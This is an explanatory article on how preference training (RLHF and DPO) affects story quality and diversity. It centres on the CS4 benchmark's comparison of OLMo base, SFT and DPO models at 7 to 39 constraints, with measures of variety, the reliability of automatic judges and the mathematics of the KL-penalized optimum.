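# Preference training and creative writing under many constraints: gains in quality and costs in diversity

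## How preference training works and how stories are scored

Preference training is a stage in developing a language model. People or another AI model judge which of two or more answers to a prompt is better, and developers use these judgements to adjust the language model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

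Creative writing is a hard case for preference training. A story has no correct answer to check against, so somebody's preference is often the only signal. Professional writers also usually work under constraints, such as earlier chapters to continue, the rules of an imagined world to respect and an editor to satisfy. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which preference training made a model's stories much better when the prompt had seven requirements but hardly better when it had 39. Preference-trained models may also lack variety, writing nearly the same story each time they get the same request.

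### From text prediction to preferences

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text. The result is called a base model. Given any opening, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Given the line "Write a short story about a dragon", a base model may write a story, or it may just as easily add more writing prompts, because web pages contain lists of them.

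Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of that uncertainty. Developers gather prompts with example answers and train the model to predict the answers. The SFT model then replies to the dragon prompt with a story almost every time, in roughly the style of its examples. But it learns to imitate all the examples equally, with no signal that one story is better than another.

The point of comparison is RLHF, which OpenAI used to make the InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these models follow explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than their predecessors. The procedure begins with pairs of responses to the same prompt. For the dragon prompt, $x$, the SFT model writes two stories. In one, a dragon too old to fly asks a child to describe the clouds. In the other, a dragon burns a village and a knight kills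 it. A reader prefers the first, so the cloud story becomes $y_w$ (the winner) and the knight story $y_l$ (the loser).

Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a story $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. They usually relate these numbers to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a reader prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the readers' actual choices most probable. Because one number covers everything a reader liked or disliked, the reward model gets no separate information about whether the story met each requirement in the prompt.

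Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes stories, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of stories that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

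Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes story $y$ for prompt $x$. The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average) over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the stories the model writes for them; $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the trained model's own stories, and it is zero when both models give every story the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily differences between the two models are penalized.

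Suppose the reference model writes the cloud story half the time and the knight story the other half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Shifting to 90% cloud stories raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and produces a KL divergence of 0.37. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for this shift is 0.04, much less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the shift is well worth making. At $\beta=2$ the penalty is 0.74, which outweighs the gain. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and because it preserves variety by guarding against mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers.

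DPO reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution (the reference model's probability for each story times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward), and by rearranging it Rafailov and colleagues could express a story's reward through the language model's own probabilities. Inserting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down:

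$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l)\big].$$

The collection $\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a prompt, a preferred story and a rejected one. The ratio $\rho_w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the preferred story's probability relative to the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected story. Before training, both ratios equal one, their logarithms are zero, and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If after some steps the cloud story has become $e^2$ (about seven) times as likely and the knight story $e^3$ (about twenty) times less likely, then with $\beta=0.1$ the bracket holds $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each training step gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

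The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred story is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected story's probability falls faster. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new stories that the model writes during training.

### Constraints

A constraint is one requirement in a prompt that a reader can check separately from the others, such as a plot event, a tone or a length. Atmakuru and colleagues asked for "atomic" constraints, which cannot be split into simpler ones, so "The dragon loses a wing and forgives the hunter" would count as two.

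CS4 rests on the idea that a model with no suitable story to retell has to compose one. Its example starts with a request for a story about a dragon, which a model could answer by retelling the best dragon story in its training data. If the story must also involve love and the sea, there are fewer stories to retell, and a third constraint, say that the dragon never speaks, leaves fewer still. With invented numbers, if the training data held 8,000 dragon stories and one in twenty met each new constraint, 400 would remain after the first constraint, 20 after the second and one after the third. Real constraints are not independent (love stories often involve sea voyages, for instance), but adding them still tends to leave fewer stories.

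### Measures of quality

Constraint satisfaction is the share of a prompt's constraints that a story meets, so a story that meets 30 of 39 scores 77%. Joint satisfaction is stricter because it counts only stories that meet every constraint. If a model met each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, 73% of its stories would meet every constraint in a prompt with three, but fewer than 2% would in a prompt with 39.

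Coherence is the degree to which the events and sentences of a story hang together. Researchers usually have another language model score it, often out of five. Atmakuru and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored stories too generously when it judged them one at a time, so they had it score each story alongside a fixed comparison story based on the same idea. A story can do well on constraint satisfaction and badly on coherence, or the reverse. If a model pastes the required plot events into a text one after another, it will satisfy many constraints but produce a bad story. A model that ignores the prompt may still produce a coherent one.

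Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one model's output over a rival's, so 50% means the two are evenly matched. Careful experimenters show each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. Win rate also depends on the opponent, so a model that beats a base model in nearly every comparison may still write mediocre stories.

### Measures of variety

Diversity is measured separately from quality. Per-prompt diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much outputs for different prompts differ. A model can have low per-prompt diversity but high across-prompt diversity if it writes the same story whenever it is asked for one about dragons, but a quite different story when asked for one about lighthouses.

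Lexical diversity is variety of wording. The standard measure is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Atmakuru and colleagues multiply the ratios for runs of two, three and four words. Because repetition increases with length, some researchers use an expectation-adjusted version. It divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary in a text of the same length.

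Self-perplexity measures how much latitude a model had as it wrote. For a story of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\big)^{-1/N},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the token in position $i$ after the ones before it. A perplexity of four means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The "self" means that the model which wrote the story also supplies the probabilities. A high value implies that the model could easily have written something else.

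Semantic diversity is how much the stories differ in meaning. A separate network turns each story into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that stories with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case the stories are treated as unrelated. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of stories.

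That average has a weakness. Imagine a large sample that falls into equally common groups of stories, identical within a group and wholly different between groups. With two groups the mean distance is about 0.5, with four it is 0.75 and with eight 0.875, so each doubling of variety moves the number less. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a remedy from ecology, where a similar calculation gives the effective number of species in a population. Let $K$ be the table of similarities among $n$ outputs, with ones on its diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are never negative and add up to one. The score is

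$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right).$$

If all $n$ outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two outputs have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. In the example with groups, the scores are 2, 4 and 8. Sixteen stories with a Vendi score of 2.6 are therefore as varied as two or three completely different stories.

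Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions, as two invented sets of one-sentence stories show.

| Three outputs for one prompt | Different word pairs | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dragon loved the knight. A wyrm adored some cavalier. One firedrake cherished her horseman. | 12 of 12 (1.00) | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| The dragon loved the knight. The dragon ate the knight. The dragon was the knight. | 8 of 12 (0.67) | 0.70 | 2.76 |

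The sentences in the first set tell the same story in different words, while the second set uses nearly the same words for three different stories. The last two columns assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two sentences in the first set and 0.3 in the second. With $n=3$ and a common similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1+2s)/3$ and the other two are $(1-s)/3$, which gives the scores in the table. In sentences this short, the shared words might affect a real embedding model's similarity scores, so the two sets are more clearly separated here than they would be in practice.

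It does occur in practice, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen stories per prompt from a base model and from its fully trained descendant. The adjusted n-gram measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram measure alone would suggest that training made the stories more varied.

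### How far automatic judges agree with readers

Most quality scores in this research come from language models acting as judges, because human readers are slow and expensive. A judge that picked between two stories at random would agree with a human reader half the time.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. It used upvotes to measure readers' preferences between stories in 2,480 human-written pairs from a Reddit forum. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched those preferences 73% of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78%. Agreement was far lower on new stories by AI. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their reward model to select the best and the worst, and asked crowd workers to choose between the two. The workers chose the story the reward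 model had rated best 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues count this as support for their model, but the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to tell apart.

Judges pick the better text partly by spotting plain errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the M-A-P group, tried to remove that help by using 1,800 pairs of texts filtered to remove grammatical errors, factual errors and large differences in length, so that the texts in each pair differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. On these pairs, standard reward models agreed with the human annotators 52.7% of the time and general-purpose judges 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two others of the same type reached only 57% and 63%. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning made their own reward models worse,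 so it doesn't reliably help. Newer models don't reliably help either. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and other judges on a sample of the same pairs and found agreement of about 51% to 64%.

AI judges also seem biased toward AI-written prose. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had 115 people rate 200 short stories, half by people and half by AI models. The raters found the human and AI stories almost equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of five. The judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every AI story a five. On the human stories, the rank correlation between its scores and the raters' was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Perplexity, distinct n-grams and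 embedding distance also barely tracked the human ratings. This is a reason not to use them to measure quality, but it doesn't count against using them to measure variety. The study used one judge model and had about two ratings per story, so its figures are rough.

Scores also depend on who is judging. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* compared five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 models. AI judges and lay readers found the models' stories more creative, but expert raters did not. Experts also disagree with each other. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites an agreement of 0.41 among experts on one set of creativity tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any judge can match them, and some AI judges do well given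 that limit. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which asked about properties of narrative such as logic and completeness, Gemini 3 Flash's marks had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median human mark, compared with 0.40 between a typical human annotator and the other two.

Judges are probably more reliable when the question is narrow. Atmakuru and colleagues report that in early checks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments of whether a story met a constraint correlated highly with human judgments. A constraint-satisfaction score therefore deserves more trust than a win rate for creativity, especially when one of the two models being compared writes in a style that judges favour.

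### Why the OLMo models recur

Measuring the effect of one training stage requires versions of the same model from just before and just after it. Developers seldom release both. For example, Qwen 3 32B has public weights, but its developers did not publish its base model.

The OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), included the complete pretraining corpus and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. CS4 used the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of that generation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published every stage, checkpoint and data point of its successor. Two of the successor's lines, Think (which reasons at length before it answers) and Instruct (which answers directly), go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable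 rewards, in which a program or checker tests whether the output meets a stated requirement. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Such openness lets researchers trace a gain in quality or a loss of variety to a particular training stage and search the training text for the sources of a story. However, the OLMo models used in both CS4 and the study by Karouzos and colleagues have about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The effects may be larger or smaller in the models that most people use.

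## How CS4 measured story quality as constraints rose from 7 to 39

The claim that preference training helps less as the number of constraints grows goes back to CS4, a story-writing benchmark that Atmakuru and colleagues released in October 2024. They mainly wanted to find out which language models can write good stories that aren't already in their training data. Searching that data for near-copies takes a lot of compute, and for many popular models it is impossible because the developers keep the data private. So they tested the models indirectly, by giving each one longer and longer lists of constraints and measuring how fast its stories got worse. Only a small part of the paper compares an SFT model with a DPO model.

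### The prompts

CS4 starts from 100 story ideas. Fifty are ideas for realistic fiction from Kindlepreneur, a website for self-publishing authors. For each of these, GPT-4 wrote 39 "instruction-based" constraints, using only the idea. For an idea about two people struggling to keep their relationship intact as they age, the constraints include a small coastal town where both have lived all their lives, a career in science for one and in the arts for the other, and the celebration of their 40th anniversary.

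The other fifty ideas come from Writing Prompts, a collection of Reddit prompts and the stories people wrote in response. For each idea, GPT-4 read a human story and listed 39 constraints that its author might have been working under. From a story about a bored astronaut who sees the moon crack, it drew constraints such as "an unexpected large-scale phenomenon in space" and a moment of shared disbelief among the crew. These story-based constraints deal more with plot than the instruction-based ones do. The original story should meet all 39 of them, but there is no guarantee that any story can meet all the constraints in an instruction-based list, though GPT-4 was told not to contradict itself.

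Early versions of both methods made the task too easy. Without limits on genre, ChatGPT tended to write fantasy, where almost any constraint is easy to meet because anything can happen. Atmakuru and colleagues therefore restricted the instruction-based ideas to realistic fiction. The first story-based constraints followed the original story sentence by sentence, so a model could have rebuilt it by joining them. The final prompt told GPT-4 to leave out names, write constraints that each affect several sentences, and ignore the order of events.

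Each list of 39 constraints yields five prompts, with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints. Each longer prompt includes all the constraints from the shorter ones. There are 500 prompts in all. Even the lowest level is demanding by the standards of the time, since the hard portion of InfoBench, an earlier test of instruction following, averaged 6.3 constraints per prompt.

### The task and the judge

GPT-4 first wrote a draft of under 500 words from the idea alone. Each model then received the idea, the draft and the constraints, and had to rewrite the draft in about 500 words to meet all the constraints.

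The draft makes stories by different models more alike, so the judge doesn't have to compare, say, a detective story with an adventure. It also keeps models from reciting the original Reddit story if they have memorized it, or from copying out a list of plot events with a few linking phrases. However, this means CS4 measures revision, and its results may not apply to stories written from scratch.

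CS4 tested six models, all with about seven billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, Gemma Instruct, Mistral Instruct, and the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo. Each wrote one story per prompt, for a total of 3,000. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the stories. To measure constraint satisfaction, it marked every constraint yes or no and quoted the sentence that met it. Partial satisfaction counted as a no. To measure coherence, it compared each story with a fixed story written with 23 constraints.

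Atmakuru and colleagues combined the two measures into a score called Quality Under $n$ Constraints:

$$\mathrm{QUC}_n=\frac{C_n}{5}\times S_n.$$

The quality score for prompts with $n$ constraints is $(C_n/5)\times S_n$, where $C_n$ is a model's average coherence mark and $S_n$ is the average share of the constraints that its stories met. A model with a coherence of 4 that meets 30 of 39 constraints scores $0.8\times0.77=0.62$. Because the score is a product, a model has to do well on both measures. In practice, the score varies mostly with satisfaction. On story-based prompts, the OLMo models' coherence (divided by five) stayed between roughly 0.67 and 0.83, while their satisfaction ranged from about 0.3 to more than 0.8.

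The Relative Creativity Score is the drop from the easiest prompts to the hardest:

$$\mathrm{RCS}_{7,39}=\mathrm{QUC}_7-\mathrm{QUC}_{39}.$$

CS4 treats a model as more creative if its story quality drops only slightly as constraints increase. The reasoning is that a model that relies on retelling existing stories will lose the most quality when it has little to retell.

### The gain from DPO at 7 and at 39 constraints

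CS4's tables give QUC at 39 constraints and RCS, but not QUC at 7 constraints, which is the sum of those two numbers. The first and last columns below are therefore calculated from the published figures.

| Constraints | OLMo version | QUC at 7 | QUC at 39 | RCS | Share of QUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-based | Base | 0.380 | 0.199 | 0.181 | 52% |
| Story-based | SFT | 0.546 | 0.326 | 0.220 | 60% |
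| Story-based | DPO | 0.710 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 52% |
| Instruction-based | Base | 0.501 | 0.196 | 0.305 | 39% |
| Instruction-based | SFT | 0.640 | 0.304 | 0.336 | 47% |
| Instruction-based | DPO | 0.724 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 42% |

On story-based prompts, DPO added 0.164 to the SFT model's score at 7 constraints but only 0.044 at 39. On instruction-based prompts, the gain fell from 0.084 to 0.002. The DPO model had the highest story-based score of the six models at 7 constraints, just ahead of Mistral, but fell to fourth at 39. None of the scores at 39 are good. If the DPO model's coherence was 0.8, its QUC of 0.370 means it met about 18 of the 39 constraints.

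The DPO model's gain shrank partly because both models' scores fell. If both scores halved, the gap between them would halve too, even though the DPO model's relative lead would be unchanged. But its relative lead also shrank. The ratio of its score to the other model's fell from 1.30 to 1.13 on story-based prompts and from 1.13 to 1.01 on instruction-based ones. If the ratios had stayed the same, the gains at 39 constraints would have been 0.098 and 0.040. The general decline in scores therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the shrinkage, and the rest needs another explanation.

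SFT improved on the base model by 0.166 at 7 story-based constraints and by 0.128 at 39. On instruction-based prompts, the improvement was 0.139 at 7 and 0.107 at 39. In both cases, about three quarters of the gain from SFT remained, whereas the gain from DPO shrank to about a quarter in one case and almost nothing in the other. Long lists of constraints therefore don't erase every difference between models. The comparison also makes judge error a less likely explanation for the drop in DPO's gain. GPT-3.5-Turbo may well make more mistakes when it checks 39 constraints at once, and random mistakes would push any two models' scores closer together. (If a quarter of its yes-or-no answers were wrong at random, differences in satisfaction would appear half as large as they were.) But such mistakes should have shrunk the gain from SFT similarly.

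The convergence between the two models is less clear when measured by the number of constraints met instead of the share. If we assume for simplicity that both models had a coherence of 0.8 throughout, then on story-based prompts the DPO model met about 1.4 more constraints than the SFT model when there were 7, and about 2.1 more when there were 39, which is a smaller share of the longer list. On instruction-based prompts, its lead fell from about 0.7 of a constraint to 0.1, so the models converged by either measure.

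Each score is based on only 50 stories, and CS4's tables give no margins of error. If individual stories' scores typically differ from their average by 0.15, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.03. By this rough estimate, the story-based gain of 0.164 at 7 constraints is clearly real, but the gain of 0.044 at 39 could be chance. The gain shrinks in both sets of prompts, so the shrinkage itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

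RCS is a poor guide to how well the models performed. On story-based prompts, the OLMo base model has the second-best RCS of the six models, although its QUC was the worst at both 7 and 39 constraints, because its score had little room to fall. A model that scored zero on every prompt would have a perfect RCS. The DPO model scored at least as well as the SFT model at both 7 and 39 constraints, but it has the worst RCS in both prompt sets, mainly because its QUC started so high. Dividing QUC at 39 by QUC at 7, as in the last column of the table, gives weak models less of an advantage. The DPO model still keeps a smaller share of its score than the SFT model, but the gap is modest, at 52% against 60% in one set and 42% against 47% in the other.

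### Longer stories and a short context window

The DPO model's stories were typically much longer than the requested 500 words or so. Their median length was 843 words with story-based constraints and 826 with instruction-based ones, compared with 572 and 542 for the SFT model. Longer stories have more room to satisfy constraints. With 39 constraints, a 500-word story has about 13 words for each, while an 843-word story has nearly 22. Atmakuru and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might explain why the DPO model still scored higher at 39 constraints.

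Length also casts doubt on the gain at 7 constraints, though probably less, because 7 constraints fit easily into 500 words. But length can't readily explain why the DPO model's lead shrank as constraints were added. Extra room should matter more with a longer list, so the lead should have grown. If both models had kept to 500 words, the lead at 39 constraints might have disappeared or even reversed.

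That reasoning assumes that the DPO model could still write long stories when the prompt was long, and perhaps it couldn't. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 7B Instruct* lists a context length of 2,048 tokens, which has to hold both the prompt and the answer. CS4 does not report its prompt lengths, but its printed examples allow an estimate. The eight constraints shown for the ageing couple average about 15 words each, so 39 would take about 600 words, and GPT-4's draft adds up to 500 more. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, a full prompt would take up around 1,500 tokens and leave room for a story of only about 400 words, compared with about 900 words with 7 constraints.

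If this is right, the DPO model's typical story fitted in the window at 7 constraints and overran it at 39. Either the software cut the story short, or the model was generating text at lengths it had not been trained on. Either would hurt the DPO model more than the SFT model, whose stories were shorter. Atmakuru and colleagues mention the DPO model's longer stories while discussing results at 39 constraints, which is some evidence against a strict cut-off, but the lengths they publish are medians over all five constraint levels. Lengths for the 39-constraint stories alone would settle the question.

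### What the DPO model still did better

An average can hide differences in the kinds of constraint each model meets. To look for these differences, Atmakuru and colleagues examined the 300 stories that the three OLMo models wrote for prompts with 39 constraints. They checked 585 constraints by hand, using the three models' stories for five of the ideas. They then gave GPT-4 all 300 stories and their own observations, asked it to refine the findings, and verified the examples it returned.

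All three models could usually include a specific action or event, or adopt a particular tone, since these constraints need little more than copying into the story. The base model failed when a constraint required some depth of character or plot, or something the reader has to infer, such as an event that reflects society's norms. All three failed at constraints that required obscure knowledge or required different characters or plot lines to interact. Only the DPO model managed plot twists, specific roles for characters, and futuristic or imaginative ideas.

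That last result is some evidence against the idea that DPO adds nothing under heavy constraints, because a twist has to fit the story around it and so is hard to supply by copying a phrase from the prompt. But the evidence is qualitative. The paper does not report how many twists the DPO model got right, and it suggests that longer stories may simply have given the model more room for them.

The judge also scored every story for grammar and likeability, and these scores fell only slightly as constraints increased. Atmakuru and colleagues conclude that preference training can still improve grammar and likeability when it no longer improves coherence. However, they compare the base model with two models trained from it, so some of the improvement must come from SFT. Preference training may have made the prose more pleasant at every constraint level while doing little to help the model fit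 39 requirements into one plot, and QUC would measure only how well theSFT and preference-trained stories met those requirements coherently.

### A very small loss of diversity

CS4 found that DPO reduced diversity only slightly. On story-based prompts, self-perplexity was 3.617 for the SFT model and 3.601 for the DPO model, a difference of less than half a percent. On instruction-based prompts, it fell from 3.675 to 3.615, or 1.6%. Model families differed far more, with Mistral at about 1.6 on story-based prompts and Gemma at about 3.7. Diversity also changed little as the number of constraints rose, although the DPO model's self-perplexity fell slightly and Llama 2's vocabulary became less varied. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out. A longer list of constraints leaves fewer training examples to draw on, but a model that can't meet every constraint also has more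 combinations to choose from.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether the DPO model keeps telling the same story. A model can be uncertain about its wording, and so have a high self-perplexity, yet end its stories the same way every time. Comparing several stories per prompt would help test for this. CS4 compared three stories per prompt for Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, but not for the OLMo models. It compared only their n-grams and did not measure semantic diversity for any model. The task probably hides differences as well, since every model had to revise the same draft. CS4 therefore gives no good reason to think that preference training reduces diversity only slightly.

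### Limits of the evidence

The comparison is based on one DPO run on one small model. GPT-4 also judged the stories by Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, with trends similar to those from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the budget did not cover the OLMo stories. Atmakuru and colleagues checked GPT-3.5-Turbo against people only on whether a story met a constraint. No human readers rated the quality of the stories, which the paper lists as a limitation. Fein and colleagues found that even the best off-the-shelf judge, a much newer model, often disagreed with readers. The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how far a competent writer's QUC would fall as constraints rose from 7 to 39 in a 500-word story.

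Later work has filled some of these gaps without repeating the comparison. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked every automatic judge it used against trained researchers or domain experts. Haw-Shiuan Chang, who supervised CS4, is a coauthor, but CS4 is not among the paper's eight tasks. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) used 250 CS4 prompts, with three runs per model and the newer GPT-5-mini as judge, to test whether techniques for reducing factual errors also reduce creativity. Applying these techniques while the models were writing changed n-gram diversity by up to about 8% in either direction but hardly changed QUC. The study did not compare SFT and DPO versions of a model, so it provides no evidence for or against the convergence.

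### Why the two models might have converged

Atmakuru and colleagues hypothesize that preference training helps a model select good stories from its training data, and that with 39 constraints there are hardly any suitable stories left to select. OLMo's training data is public, but they did not search it to see whether the model's stories came from there. The gain from DPO held up better on story-based prompts, whose constraints come from a real story that was on the internet, than on instruction-based prompts, which may have no matching story. This fits the hypothesis, but the two sets differ in many other ways, and the GPT-4 draft was meant to keep models from reciting the original story.

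The preference data provide a simpler explanation. CS4 describes its result as a finding about "learning from human feedback", but the preferences used to train this model came from GPT-4. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OLMo, calls them "distilled preference data". The model card identifies the dataset as a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which the 2023 paper *UltraFeedback* describes as the largest preference collection of its time.

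UltraFeedback holds about 64,000 prompts. According to *iREPO* (2024), they come from general sources such as ShareGPT, which collects people's conversations with ChatGPT, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 graded the answers on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make pairs for DPO, researchers usually take the highest-scoring answer as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a model trained this way learns from stronger models and not directly from people.

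This recipe was not designed to teach a model to meet dozens of story requirements at once. Only one of the four criteria concerns following the prompt, and most of the prompts probably contain a few requirements at most. Even if a prompt did have 39, each pair would still get only one overall verdict. The DPO model improved considerably on requests more like its training data. Groeneveld and colleagues report that its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test with general user requests, rose from 57.0% after SFT to 69.3% after DPO. A model that had learned from such data might well do better with 7 constraints and no better with 39, whether or not it was retelling stories.

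This model may also have been too weak for any preference data to help. It had to keep track of a draft and 39 requirements while writing, possibly with too small a context window. DPO did not make it more capable in general, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 47.3% to 46.2%. Groeneveld and colleagues also note that the fine-tuning data had been put together for Llama models and might not suit OLMo. Size alone can't explain the model's low scores, because Gemma and Mistral have about as many parameters and scored around 0.6 on the longest instruction-based prompts, twice as high as either OLMo model.

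These explanations lead to different predictions. If the preference data caused the loss of the gain at 39 constraints, training on comparisons or rewards that track individual constraints should restore it, even in a model of the same size. If the model was too weak or its context window too small, the same kind of preference data should help more in a stronger model with a longer window. If preference training can only select, the stories it favours should have recognizable sources in the training data, and the gain should fade where the data lacks such sources, however capable the model is.

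## The argument that preference training selects stories and does not create them

Atmakuru and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain from DPO to a shortage of suitable stories. An SFT model can already write both good and bad stories for a simple prompt, and DPO uses readers' preferences to raise the share of good ones. Each added constraint rules out more stories, and at 39 constraints so few are left that favouring the better ones makes little difference. The model can learn to favour the most coherent stories when many training stories fit the prompt, but if only one fits, they write, preference data "will not help LLMs increase the story quality or compose new stories".

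The argument makes two claims. The first is that preference training only changes how often a model writes stories it could already write. The second is that these are, in substance, stories from the training data. The mathematics of preference training supports only the first claim, which rules out much less than it seems to.

### The best possible result of training

Take a single prompt $x$, and let $q$ be any distribution over stories that training might produce. RLHF looks for the $q$ with the highest value of

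$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The number $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all stories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

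Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a short proof. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the KL divergence between $q$ and $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi^*]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]+\log Z(x).$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging turns this into

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

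The first term is the same for every $q$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best answer. It is the ideal result of both RLHF and DPO.

The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two stories, where $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

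In the earlier example, the reference model wrote the cloud story and the knight story equally often, and the cloud story had a reward of 1 and the knight story a reward of 0. At $\beta=2$ the ideal model writes the cloud story 62% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ it writes it almost every time. Korbak and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior.

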